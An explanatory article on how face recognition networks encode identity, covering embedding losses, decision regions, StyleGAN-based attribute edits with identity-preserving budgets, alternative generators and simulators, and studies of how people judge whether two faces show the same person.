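# How face recognition networks represent identity: evidence from semantic perturbation and certification

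## How a face recognition network decides whose face it sees

A face recognition network is a program that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. It is a neural network, which means its behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights tuned on examples. Other software compares the lists from two photographs and reports the same person if they are close together or different people if they are far apart. Phones use this technology to unlock, airports use it at security, and police forces use it to search photo collections for a suspect.

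The list of numbers is called an *embedding* (biometric engineers also say *template*). None of its entries is labeled "nose" or "age", and no part of the network holds a definition of a person, so researchers have to find out by experiment what the network treats as the same person. They put glasses on a face, make it older or turn the head, and watch for the point at which the answer changes. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, ran experiments of this kind on three widely used networks. They searched for small changes to a face that make recognition fail. They also built smoothed versions of the networks, which average the answer over many random variants of a face, and computed how far a face can change while the averaged answer provably stays the same.

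### From photograph to embedding

Suppose a camera at an office door photographs Alice, whose picture the system already holds. In the procedure described in *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo et al., 2018), software first locates five points on the face (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth). It uses them to cut out a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, so that every face reaches the network at about the same size and position. The crop then passes through a convolutional network, a stack of layers (here 50 or 100) that slide small filters across the image. The network outputs 512 numbers, which form a vector called an embedding. Dividing the embedding by its length places it on the surface of a sphere of radius one in 512-dimensional space, so only its direction matters from then on.

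To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$, the system takes the cosine of the angle between them, which for vectors of length one is a plain sum of products:

$$\cos\theta = \sum_{k=1}^{512} a_k b_k$$

The cosine of the angle $\theta$ between two embeddings, $a$ and $b$, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some papers report cosine distance, $1-\cos\theta$, and others report straight-line (Euclidean) distance. On the unit sphere, each can be calculated from the other because $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, illustrated their 128-number embedding with faces in varied pose and lighting. A cut-off of 1.1 on the squared distance, equivalent to a cosine of 0.45, classified every pair in that illustration correctly.

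### One comparison or a search

In *verification*, Alice says who she is, and the system compares the new embedding only with hers. It accepts her if the similarity reaches a threshold. In *identification*, nobody gives a name, so the system compares the new embedding with those of all the known faces stored in its *gallery* and returns the best match. Many systems also require the best match to reach a threshold, so that they don't give a stranger someone else's name. According to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from NIST, the US standards institute that tests commercial algorithms, whether a system needs this threshold depends on its use. A ranked list without a threshold suits a police investigation in which people review the candidates. Aircraft boarding needs a threshold because false matches must be rare and staff seldom step in.

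Verification and identification can give conflicting results for the same photograph. The example below uses invented similarities, a verification threshold of 0.40, and a gallery that includes Alice and her colleague Becky.

| New photograph | Similarity to Alice | Similarity to Becky | Verified as Alice? | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice as usual | 0.72 | 0.21 | yes | Alice |
| Alice in new glasses | 0.48 | 0.53 | yes | Becky |
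| Alice in poor light | 0.35 | 0.18 | no | Alice |

The glasses make Alice look less similar to her own stored picture, but the similarity stays above the threshold, so she still passes verification. In a search, however, the network identifies her as Becky, whose picture is now a closer match. In poor light, Alice's similarity to her own picture falls below the threshold, so she fails verification, but a search still identifies her correctly because her picture remains the closest match. A report that a change "fooled" a network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task the network was doing. Pérez and colleagues tested identification, so a failure in their experiments means that somebody else in the gallery matched better.

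The photograph in the glasses row would also pass verification as Becky, with a similarity of 0.53, even if the stored pictures of Alice and Becky are very dissimilar. Two pictures can each match a third without matching each other, whereas if A is the same person as B and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.

Operators set the threshold as a matter of policy, usually to keep false matches at a rate they can tolerate. NIST warns that scores differ in scale from one developer to the next and are not probabilities of a match. NIST explains in the same guide that searching a gallery, or identification, is harder than verification because the algorithm must give a low score to every enrolled person except the right one. The gallery for NIST's demographic tests holds 727,975 images of 349,746 people. Labeling errors can exaggerate the measured gap between the two tasks. On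 MegaFace, a test with a million distractor images, Deng and colleagues first got 81.03% for identification and 96.98% for verification. After they corrected many wrong labels in the test set by hand, the figures were 98.35% and 98.48%.

### What training rewards

The weights come from training on photographs sorted by person. A formula called a loss scores the network's output, lower being better, and training nudges the weights to bring the score down. FaceNet uses the *triplet loss*. Each triplet holds an anchor photograph $x^a$, a positive $x^p$ of the same person and a negative $x^n$ of someone else. With $f(x)$ for the embedding of photograph $x$, the loss is

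$$L=\sum_i \Big[\lVert f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^n)\rVert^2+\alpha\Big]_+$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $\alpha$ is a margin, 0.2 in FaceNet. If the positive lies at squared distance 0.5 and the negative at 0.6, the triplet costs 0.1. Move the negative out to 0.8 and the cost is zero, so training has no further reason to touch it. Most random triplets already cost nothing. Schroff and colleagues therefore picked negatives that were farther away than the positive but still inside the margin, because the very hardest negatives could make training collapse, with every face getting the same embedding. They also preferred this loss because it lets one person's photographs spread out, where an earlier loss pushed them all toward a single point.

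ArcFace treats training as a classification problem. Every person $j$ in the training set gets a learned vector, the class centre, and $\theta_j$ is the angle between a photograph's embedding and that centre. Each photograph then gives every person a score $z_j$. For the person it really shows, $y$, the score is $z_y=s\cos(\theta_y+m)$, and for everyone else it is $z_j=s\cos\theta_j$. The *angular-margin loss* for that photograph is

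$$\ell=-\log p_y,\qquad p_y=\frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_k\exp(z_k)}$$

where $k$ runs over everyone in the training set, and training lowers the average of $\ell$ over all photographs. The fraction $p_y$ is the probability that training assigns to the right person. The margin $m$ is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and it makes the task harder on purpose. An embedding 40 degrees from its own centre counts as if it were 69 degrees away, so it comes out ahead only if every other centre is farther off than that. The scale $s$, set to 64, sharpens the contest: a lead of 0.1 in cosine multiplies the odds by about 600. Once training ends, Deng and colleagues throw the class centres away. They were the nearest thing the system had to a record of individual people, and they described the people in the training set, never Alice.

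*AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) keeps this scheme but makes the margin depend on image quality, so that training does not emphasise faces too blurred to recognise. It estimates quality from the length of the embedding before normalisation. *DaliID* (2023) writes this length, measured relative to the rest of the training batch, as $q$. AdaFace adds $-mq$ to the angle and subtracts $mq+m$ as a further penalty. When $q=-1$, which indicates a poor image, the penalty is zero and ArcFace's margin remains, while at $q=0$ the angle is unchanged and only the penalty applies.

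Identity labels are the only annotations either formula uses. Neither has a term for glasses, age, pose or expression, so an attribute affects training only through the photographs that share a label. If the training set shows a man with and without his glasses, the loss falls when the network places those pictures closer together. If he wears them in every picture, nothing discourages the network from using the glasses to identify him. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) found that attributes do affect the embedding, although the networks weren't explicitly trained to encode them.

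### What "the same person" can mean here

If no component defines a person, a phrase like "the network's notion of identity" needs some other meaning. The workable one is the *decision region*: the set of faces, or of embeddings, that get one answer. Leroy and colleagues put it formally. A rule $r$ assigns each embedding $e$ either to a known person or to "unidentified", and the decision region of person $i$ is

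$$R_i=\{e : r(e)=i\}$$

The shape of Alice's region depends on the task. In verification with threshold $t$, it is a round cap on the sphere containing every direction whose cosine with her stored embedding $g$ is at least $t$. At a threshold of 0.40, the cap extends 66 degrees from its centre and may overlap Becky's. In identification by best match, the regions don't overlap. Alice's region contains the directions closer to her embedding than to anyone else's, and its border with Becky's runs halfway between their embeddings. Adding a colleague to the gallery can shrink Alice's region but cannot enlarge it, even though the network and her picture are unchanged.

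Identity measured this way therefore depends on the network, its gallery and its rule together. That is a limitation, but the definition is testable. It also makes errors easy to describe. A photograph of Alice whose embedding falls outside her region is a miss, and one of Becky whose embedding falls inside Alice's region is a false match. A decision region does not show why the network gave an answer, because two networks could have the same decision region for Alice while using different features of her face.

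To estimate how much room there is around each person, Leroy and colleagues measured average distances on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has about 13,000 photographs of 5,749 people. SphereFaceR in the table comes from another line of angular losses. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the best threshold classifies correctly.

| Network | Architecture | Distance used | Within one identity | Between identities | Accuracy |
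|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | ResNet18 | cosine | 0.327 | 0.994 | 99.74% |
| ArcFace | ResNet50 | cosine | 0.290 | 0.996 | 99.91% |
| AdaFace | ResNet18 | cosine | 0.370 | 0.995 | 99.53% |
| SphereFaceR | iResNet100 | cosine | 0.276 | 0.993 | 99.83% |
| FaceNet | Inception-ResNet v1 | Euclidean | 0.670 | 1.376 | 98.51% |

The embeddings of two different people are typically a cosine distance of 0.996 apart, which is almost a right angle and about what two random directions in 512 dimensions would give. Two pictures of the same person are also surprisingly far apart, typically at a distance of 0.290. This corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, half the angle between strangers. Each person's region is therefore large enough for attributes to change a face's embedding considerably without moving it outside the region.

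FaceNet's lower ratio, about two against more than three for the ResNet50 ArcFace, does not show that it separates identities less well, because the two models' figures use different distance measures. Converted to cosine distance, FaceNet's figures are roughly 0.22 and 0.95. The models also differ in training data. The ArcFace models were trained on 5.18 million images and the FaceNet and AdaFace models on 3.31 million, so the loss alone may not explain any gap between them. This FaceNet is also a public reimplementation, and Google trained the original on between 100 and 200 million face images.

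The average angle between strangers overstates how well a network separates people, because search errors depend mostly on the most similar stranger. For an ArcFace network trained on a smaller dataset, Deng and colleagues report that an LFW photograph lies 28 degrees on average from the centre of its person's embeddings, while the nearest other person's centre lies about 67 degrees from that centre. That still leaves a margin, but a much smaller one than the average right angle between strangers suggests.

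### Networks in current use

Researchers have been replacing convolutional networks with transformers, which relate every patch of an image to every other patch. *LVFace* (2025) builds a large transformer for faces, and *FaceMoE* (2026) tests two types of transformer on low-resolution pictures. But the output has barely changed. The transformers in *VTF900* (2026), a benchmark for matching thermal images to ordinary photographs, still produce 512 numbers scaled to length one. FaceNet is also still in use, and *Beyond Humans* (2026) uses it to extract embeddings from animal faces.

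Commercial systems are harder to describe. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced top results in NIST's identification test in August 2026, but a high score doesn't show how a system works. In its 2018 evaluation, NIST received the algorithms as compiled libraries and ran them as black boxes, and its report does not describe how they work. Researchers who need to look inside a network use open ones such as ArcFace and FaceNet, and it is an open question whether their findings hold for the systems at airports.

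### Adversarial examples

A face recognition network that is accurate on ordinary photographs can still fail on an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network err. Pérez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015, who showed that pixel changes too faint for a person to notice could severely reduce the accuracy of image classifiers. The attacker usually finds such a change by calculating which small adjustment to the input most increases the network's error, applying it, and repeating the process within a fixed limit. Pixel changes of this sort reveal little about how glasses or age affect recognition. Pérez and colleagues used the same method with an image generator to adjust pose, age, smile, eyeglasses and apparent gender instead. Attacks of this kind remain a concern,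 and *StyleAT* (2026) is a recent attempt at a defence. Even when a search finds no adversarial example, a better search might find one.

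## Changing a face's attributes while keeping the person the same

Testing whether glasses affect a face recognition network requires two pictures of the same person that differ only in the glasses. Ordinary photographs seldom provide such a pair, because the person's pose, age or lighting usually differs too. Image generators can create one through a *semantic perturbation*, a change to an attribute that people have a word for, such as age or smile. Choosing the size of the change is difficult because it must be large enough to test the network but small enough that the picture still shows the same person.

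### From latent code to face

Pérez and colleagues change faces using StyleGAN, a face generator that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which means it was trained alongside a second network. The second network learned to tell generated pictures from real photographs, while the generator learned to make pictures that were harder to tell apart from them. The trained generator turns a list of numbers into a face, and a small change to the numbers usually changes the face slightly.

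In StyleGAN, an eight-layer network first converts 512 random numbers, $z$, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, into another 512 numbers, $w$, called the *latent code*. An 18-layer network then builds the picture, starting from a fixed block of 4 by 4 cells and doubling the resolution until it reaches 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At every layer, $w$ sets the strength of each visual feature. It controls pose, face shape and eyeglasses in the coarse layers, and mostly colour in the finest layers. Separate random noise places individual hairs and freckles without changing who is shown.

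Converting $z$ to $w$ makes controlled changes easier. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. Every $z$ still has to produce a plausible face, so the mapping from $z$ to facial attributes becomes curved to leave out that combination, and moving in a straight line toward longer hair may also change apparent gender. The codes $w$ don't have to follow any fixed distribution. Karras and colleagues argue that training can therefore undo much of the curvature, so that moving in a straight line through $w$ comes closer to changing one attribute at a time.

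### A direction for each attribute

None of the 512 numbers in $w$ stands for age or glasses. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) located the attributes by experiment. They trained a separate network on CelebA, a collection of labeled celebrity photographs, to score any face for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. The network also marks the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, and they used these points to calculate which way the head turns. They then generated and scored 500,000 random faces. They needed that many partly because few wore glasses.

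For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They left out the rest because the scores are unreliable for ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged people. They then fitted a linear support vector machine to 70% of the faces they kept. This method places a flat boundary between two groups of latent codes, such as those for faces with glasses and those for faces without. The direction for glasses is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary. Adding a multiple of it to a code moves the face toward wearing glasses, and subtracting one moves it away.

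A flat boundary works fairly well, although it is a simplification. On PGGAN, an older generator, it correctly classified more than 95% of the held-out extreme faces and more than 75% of the 480,000 faces that were not extreme. It separated StyleGAN's $w$ codes even more cleanly. The method also determines what the attributes mean. "Pose" covers turning the head left or right, but not nodding or tilting it, and "gender" is the yes-or-no label CelebA gives to a person's appearance.

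### How large a change leaves the same person

Pérez and colleagues stacked the five directions as the rows of a matrix $V$, which has 5 rows and 512 columns. Five numbers, collected in a vector $\delta$, set how far to move along each direction:

$$w^\star = w + V^\top\delta = w+\delta_1v_1+\delta_2v_2+\delta_3v_3+\delta_4v_4+\delta_5v_5$$

Here $v_1$ to $v_5$ are the directions for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. The code $w$ produces Alice, and $w^\star$ produces an altered Alice. Confining the change to these five directions out of 512 rules out most of the ways one generated face can turn into another, and searching for damaging changes then takes much less computation.

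Moving a face too far toward "old" or "male" in latent space turns it into a different person. Pérez and colleagues therefore gave each attribute a budget, $\epsilon_i$, the largest change in that attribute alone that they assume preserves identity. They set the budgets by eye after exploring StyleGAN's output at length, choosing values at which the faces looked good and arguably still showed the original person. Other viewers might choose different values. The budgets are distances in latent space, so an age change of 0.5 does not correspond to a fixed number of years.

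If each attribute could run to its own limit regardless of the others, Alice could become older, turned, smiling, bespectacled and more masculine all at once. Pérez and colleagues make the attributes share one allowance instead:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_{M,2}=\sqrt{\delta^\top M\delta}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\epsilon_i}\right)^2}\le 1,\qquad M=\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon_1^2},\dots,\frac{1}{\epsilon_5^2}\right)$$

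$M$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\epsilon_i^2$. To measure the size of a change, we divide the change in each of the five attributes by its budget, square the results, add them and take the square root. The change is allowed if its size is at most 1. The last three columns of the table give the squares for three example changes.

| Attribute | Budget | Entry in $M$ | Pose, age and eyeglasses moved by 0.25 each | The same, plus 0.6 of smile | All five budgets in full |
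|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Age | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smile | 0.8 | 1.5625 | 0 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Square root of the sum** | | | **0.87** | **1.15** | **2.24** |

Changing pose, age and eyeglasses by half their budgets stays within the combined limit of 1. Also changing smile by 0.6 exceeds that limit, even though the budget for smile alone is 0.8. Using all five budgets in full gives $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. If all five attributes change in equal proportion, each can use only about 45% of its budget.

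The set of allowed changes is the *identity-preserving region*. With two attributes, the condition describes an ellipse whose half-widths are the two budgets. With five it describes an ellipsoid, long in the direction of smile and short in the direction of gender. Budgets alone don't settle this shape, because a tilted ellipse can pass through the same points on the axes. For pose and age, a tilt means putting some number $c$ in the off-diagonal places of $M$:

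$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&c\\c&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{area}=\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{16-c^2}}$$

Pérez and colleagues use the smallest ellipsoid through the budget points. The area is smallest when $c=0$, which leaves the ellipse untilted. This is also the only ellipse that stays within both budgets everywhere. At $c=2$, for example, some combined changes would push pose to 0.58, over its budget. The published workshop version, *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* by Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, keeps the same construction.

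The argument shows which ellipsoid is best, but not that the pictures of one person form an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid is convenient because a search that strays outside it can return to the nearest allowed point with little calculation. A box with the same five budgets would have about six times the volume, and the derivation does not show that the extra combinations it allows would change the person. The region also has the same size and shape around every face, and it allows as much movement toward youth as toward old age.

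### Where the construction is weak

Attributes that go together in the training photographs tend to change together in the generator, a problem known as *entanglement*. Older men wear glasses more often than younger women do, for instance, so a direction fitted to age may also point partly toward glasses. If the two directions had a cosine of 0.4 (an invented figure), a step of length 1 toward old age would also carry the code 0.4 toward glasses. Shen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the overlap, replacing $v_{\text{age}}$ with

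$$v_{\text{age}}-(v_{\text{age}}^\top v_{\text{glasses}})\,v_{\text{glasses}}$$

The correction helps with $z$ codes but makes almost no difference with $w$ codes, because nearly all the directions there are already at right angles. Attributes in $w$ can still change together. When Shen and colleagues moved StyleGAN's $w$ codes toward old age, the age score rose by 0.54 and the eyeglasses score by 0.20. Right angles between directions therefore don't guarantee independent changes in the picture. This complicates the use of $M$, which would count such a change against the age budget alone. If the network then failed to recognise the face, the failure would be attributed to age even though the glasses might have caused it.

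Entanglement grows as a face is moved further from its starting point. When Shen and colleagues moved one PGGAN face far enough along the gender direction, it no longer looked like the original person. Pérez and colleagues also noticed much more entanglement in large changes than in changes within the budgets. They suggest that straight directions may be reasonable close to a face but misleading further away, which is a reason to keep the region small.

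The age direction works badly for children's faces. Pérez and colleagues report that a given step along it changes an adult's face little but rapidly alters several features of a child's. A budget of 0.5 therefore allows much larger changes to a child's face than to an adult's. Image quality also drops as the apparent age approaches childhood, and some of their example images show changes of this kind that fail to preserve identity.

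At extreme poses, the generator produces visible flaws (artefacts). Pérez and colleagues attributed some apparent recognition failures mostly to these flaws, so the network may have been reacting to a damaged picture rather than a turned head. They used the original StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2020) redesigned in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* to remove several of its characteristic artefacts. Repeating the tests with the newer version could show how many of the failures the generator caused.

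Eyeglasses raise a different problem because a person either wears them or doesn't. Within the budgets, glasses can change colour, appear or vanish. How far a latent code must move before glasses appear depends on how close it started to the boundary between faces with and without glasses, so the same 0.25 may put glasses on one face and leave another visibly unchanged. The number in $\delta$ measures movement in latent space, not how much the picture changes.

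Pérez and colleagues found this mismatch more generally. Among faces changed beyond the region, some with a large $\lVert\delta\rVert_{M,2}$ still had much in common with the original, while some with a small one did not. They conclude that their measure of identity is promising but may be suboptimal.

The generator's training images also limit this method. Pérez and colleagues presume that StyleGAN's training data is biased and that the generated faces are less diverse as a result. The choice of data can also change which attributes are entangled. Shen and colleagues found that smile and gender were unrelated in CelebA-HQ, the celebrity photographs used to train PGGAN, but correlated in Flickr-Faces-HQ, the dataset they used with StyleGAN.

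The faces are also synthetic. Pérez and colleagues generated 100,000 and counted each as a different person. To alter a photograph of a real person, an experimenter would first have to find a latent code that reproduces it. Shen and colleagues tried finding the code with a search, which takes about three minutes per picture, and with a trained network, which takes less than a tenth of a second. The search preserved identity and facial detail better, but neither method reliably reproduces a photograph exactly, and any error in the reproduction would be mixed with the effect of changing the attribute.

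The five attributes leave out lighting, hair colour, beards and make-up, among other things. Shen and colleagues' method can add any attribute that has a classifier. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) avoids the classifier by first finding the main directions of variation, which a person then inspects and names. Each added direction would still need a budget, and there is no automatic way to set one.

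The budgets have to be checked against something other than a face recognition network, because what such a network treats as a change of identity is what Pérez and colleagues set out to test. Shen and colleagues measured how much each kind of edit in $w$ changed a network's identity features, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was 0.46 for pose, 0.40 for gender, 0.37 for eyeglasses, 0.28 for age and 0.21 for smile. The low figure for smile fits its large budget, but pose changed the features more than gender did, even though the budget for pose is two and a half times the budget for gender. Because these figures depend on a network's identity features, they can't show which budget is wrong.

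### Other ways to make controlled changes

GAN-Control, a generator that Shoshan, Bhonker and colleagues (2021) describe in *GAN-Control*, builds the separation of attributes into training. Its latent code has separate blocks for identity, pose, expression, age, lighting and hair colour, plus one for everything else. During training, some pairs of pictures share a single block, for example the one for age. Apart from a scaling constant, the training penalty for attribute $k$ on a pair of pictures is

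$$\ell_k=\begin{cases}\max(d_k-\tau_k^+,\,0)&\text{if the pictures share block }k\\ \max(\tau_k^--d_k,\,0)&\text{if they do not}\end{cases}$$

Here $d_k$ is the difference between the pictures in attribute $k$, as measured by an existing network such as an age estimator, and $\tau_k^+$ and $\tau_k^-$ are thresholds. Pictures must look about equally old if they share an age block and different in age if they don't. Afterwards, small networks learn to translate ordinary units into blocks, so a user can ask for a 40-year-old with the head turned 20 degrees.

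Shoshan and colleagues compared it with two generators that get their control from computer graphics. *Disentangled and Controllable Face Image Generation via 3D Imitative-Contrastive Learning* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents one of them, DiscoFaceGAN, which takes guidance from a 3D face model. The other, ConfigNet, learns from rendered faces as well as photographs. The errors in the table are average differences between the requested value and the value an estimator measured from the picture. The identity columns give average distances between ArcFace embeddings, for pairs of faces with the same identity block (or its equivalent) and for randomly generated faces.

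| Generator | Pose error | Age error | Distance, same identity | Distance, random faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-Control | 2.29° | 2.02 years | 0.68 | 1.90 |
| DiscoFaceGAN | 3.92° | no age control | 0.83 | 1.73 |
| ConfigNet | 6.9° | no age control | 1.07 | 1.63 |

For pose and age, GAN-Control works better than the five directions in $V$, because "20 degrees" and "ten years" mean the same for every face. When age varied as well, the distance within one identity rose only from 0.68 to 0.75. But GAN-Control has no control for eyeglasses, and ArcFace supplied the identity measurements both in training and in this comparison. The generator has learned to keep constant whatever ArcFace treats as identity, so it is poorly suited to testing ArcFace itself.

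A later use of the tool has the same circularity. Leroy and colleagues generated more than 120,000 pictures with GAN-Control and checked that the variants of each face stayed about as close together in the networks' embeddings as real photographs of one person do. This check suits their study of the embedding within a single identity, but a study of recognition failures could not use it as a filter because it would remove the failures.

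Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many small steps, can also change a face's attributes. Leroy and colleagues tried Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates faces from an ArcFace embedding, but in 2025 they still judged that GAN-Control balanced control, picture quality and efficiency better. Arc2Face also relies on ArcFace's own representation of identity, so it can't be used to test that network independently either. Diffusion editors that follow written instructions can change attributes for which nobody has fitted a direction, such as a scar or a hat. But an instruction like "slightly older" has no fixed size, so a tester would need to define an equivalent of $\delta$ before setting a budget.

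In a simulator, identity can be set directly. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) uses FLAME, a 3D head model whose range of shapes comes from 3,800 scans of human heads. Some parameters set the head's shape and skin texture, and others set expression, pose and lighting. Two pictures with the same shape and texture show the same person by construction, even if the head turns to full profile, so no network or viewer has to confirm it. However, there is no control for eyeglasses or age, and changing the head's shape to make it look older would, by the simulator's definition, create another person.

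The other weakness is realism, so Ruiz and colleagues tested whether a simulator can expose a flaw they knew to be real. They trained one network on photographs without faces turned far to one side, a second without faces turned far to the opposite side, and a third on all the photographs. They then used each network to compare simulated frontal and turned views of 25 people. At full profile on the side missing from the first network's training, its similarity score was 0.18 lower than the third network's, while the second network's was only 0.01 lower. On the opposite side, the second network's score was 0.16 lower than the third's, but the first network's was also 0.10 lower. The simulator exposed both planted weaknesses, but it isolated the second less clearly.

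This success may not carry over to other attributes. Pose is unusually easy to check because software can measure it in a real photograph and reproduce the same angle in the simulator. Shape and texture have so many dimensions that, according to Ruiz and colleagues, it is almost impossible to find a real face very close to a given simulated one.

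## How people judge whether two faces show the same person

When a face recognition network fails to match an altered picture of Alice, the failure is a mistake only if the picture still shows Alice. Suppose a search finds 100 altered faces that a network no longer recognises, but people say that 30 of them show somebody else. The network then made only 70 mistakes. Pérez and colleagues could not make this correction, because they set the attribute budgets by eye and did not have other people judge the faces. They do accept human judgement as the standard, since they warn that an observer may no longer see the same person in a face altered beyond the budgets.

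Whether two photographs of real people show the same person doesn't depend on how the pictures look. Records can establish that a man of 60 is the boy in a school picture even if nobody can see the resemblance. Generated faces don't depict real people, so two of them can "show the same person" only in the sense that they look like the same person to some judge.

### When another network is the judge

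The easiest way to check whether two faces show the same person is to use another face recognition network, as Leroy and colleagues did for their GAN-Control pictures. But this method is circular in a test of recognition failures, because it filters out the failures the test is meant to find.

Suppose an experimenter adds glasses to 100 faces. People would still judge each edited face to show the same person as the original, but the network fails to match 20 of them. If the experimenter uses the same network to filter out pictures that no longer show the same person, it will remove those 20 and match the remaining 80. The test will then show no failures, however badly the network handles glasses.

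A different network is a better judge only if it makes different mistakes. If it rejects 15 of the same 20 pictures and accepts the rest, the measured failure rate will be 5 in 85, or 6%, when the true rate is 20%. Some overlap is likely. Leroy and colleagues found, for instance, that largely the same attributes most affect the distances between people in FaceNet and ArcFace. The judge can also be too lenient, because if it ignores a feature that people use to tell individuals apart, it will accept pictures that people would say show someone else. A tested network that rejects those pictures will then be marked wrong, even though people would reject them too.

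Leroy and colleagues call a network $f$ invariant to an attribute if $f(t(x))\approx f(x)$ for every change $t$ to that attribute that preserves the identity of the person in picture $x$. To apply this definition, we must already know which changes preserve identity. If we count a change as identity-preserving only when the embeddings before and after it are close, we exclude every change that could violate the definition, so every network passes.

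### Nine opinions on every pair

In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) instead asked people to judge whether two faces showed the same person. They needed generated faces with reliable identity labels to measure how face recognition accuracy differs by race and gender. Their generator, EG3D, models the head in three dimensions, so they could turn it by an exact angle. From 1,000 random faces, they selected 100 that looked realistic and differed from one another. They moved each face along directions for race and gender to make six versions: a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (white, Black and East Asian). The resulting 600 faces, which they call prototypes, served as the individuals in the study.

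Liang and colleagues made 16 variants of each prototype by turning the head 15 or 30 degrees to either side, lighting the face from four directions, or shifting its apparent age or expression two steps each way. They paired prototypes with their own variants to make 12,000 pairs intended to show one person, and with faces made from other prototypes of the same race and gender to make 36,000 pairs intended to show two people.

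Nine people judged each pair, choosing one of five answers from "likely same" to "likely different". In total, 1,905 people gave 432,000 judgements. Liang and colleagues scored the answers from 0 (same person) to 1 (different people), dropped the two highest and two lowest for each pair, and averaged the other five. They counted a pair as one person if the average was 0.3 or less. For example, if the nine answers were 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the middle five would average 0.25, and the pair would count as one person although two of the nine people thought otherwise. With a cut-off of 0.2, it would count as two people. Liang and colleagues also tried cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.4 and found the same broad pattern in the networks' errors.

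People generally saw a prototype and its variants as the same person, and this was consistent across pose, lighting, age and expression. But they disagreed with the intended label on a significant number of pairs, which Liang and colleagues attribute to faults in the generated pictures or to natural differences in perception.

Individual judgements varied more than the averages suggest. The typical standard deviation among the nine answers was about 0.3. Liang and colleagues regard this as good consistency, but neighbouring answers on the scale are only 0.25 apart, so one viewer's opinion is an unreliable guide to what nine would say. This is a reason for caution about budgets that a few researchers set by eye.

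The test may also have been easier than it sounds. Each prototype has 16 variants but 20 pairs intended to show one person, so four of the pairs apparently compare a picture with itself. Variants of one prototype tend to share a hairstyle, so people may have matched the hair instead of the face, although Liang and colleagues report similar trends after removing the hair. People generally recognise faces from their own demographic group better than faces from other groups, and the researchers could not ensure that their judges came from different parts of the world.

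Three face recognition networks, two trained with ArcFace's loss and one with SphereFace's, reacted more strongly than people did to some changes to a face. The networks' similarity scores fell as the head turned away from the front, even though people still tended to see the same person. Pose and expression affected the networks more than age and lighting did. This ranking depends partly on the sizes of the changes, because a 30-degree turn and two steps of age have no common unit.

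### Changes that turn one person into another

Psychologists have looked for changes that make a face look like someone else. For *Reverse engineering the face space*, Abudarham and Yovel (2016) asked 55 students to rate photographs of 100 white men without glasses or facial hair. Each student rated four of 20 features, such as lip thickness, jaw width and eye colour, on all 100 faces. The average ratings gave each face 20 numbers, which fix its position in a *face space*. The distance between two faces is the sum of the differences between their numbers. Another 20 students rated the ten closest pairs 4.2 out of 6 for similarity and the ten most distant pairs 1.76, so faces that were closer in the space also looked more alike.

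Abudarham and Yovel then asked which of the 20 features matter most. They reasoned that people would identify faces by features they can judge reliably, so they measured how well raters agreed on each one. The typical correlation between two raters was 0.80 for lip thickness and 0.77 for hair colour, but only 0.37 for the distance between the eyes and 0.34 for mouth size. Another 36 people, who compared faces in pairs, produced a similar ranking.

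To test the idea, they edited 15 faces, replacing five features at a time with features from other men in the collection. They showed each edited face to viewers beside a different photograph of the original man, so that viewers couldn't simply match one image to the other. The 48 viewers rated pairs from 1 (definitely the same person) to 6 (definitely different people). They also rated unedited pairs of the same man and pairs of different men, which supplied the two ends of the scale:

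$$D=\frac{r_{\text{edited}}-r_{\text{same}}}{r_{\text{different}}-r_{\text{same}}}$$

Each $r$ is an average rating. For example, if unedited pairs scored 1.5, pairs of different men 5.5 and an edited face 3.5, $D$ would be 0.5, halfway between the same man and a stranger. The table gives the actual results.

| Features replaced | Replacement | Distance moved in face space | Perceived difference $D$ |
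|---|---|---|---|
| Lip thickness, hair colour, eye colour, eye shape, eyebrow thickness | As different as possible | 24.11 | 1.03 |
| The same five | From a random man | 16.29 | 0.92 |
| Mouth size, eye distance, face proportions, skin colour, nose size | As different as possible | 20.79 | 0.47 |

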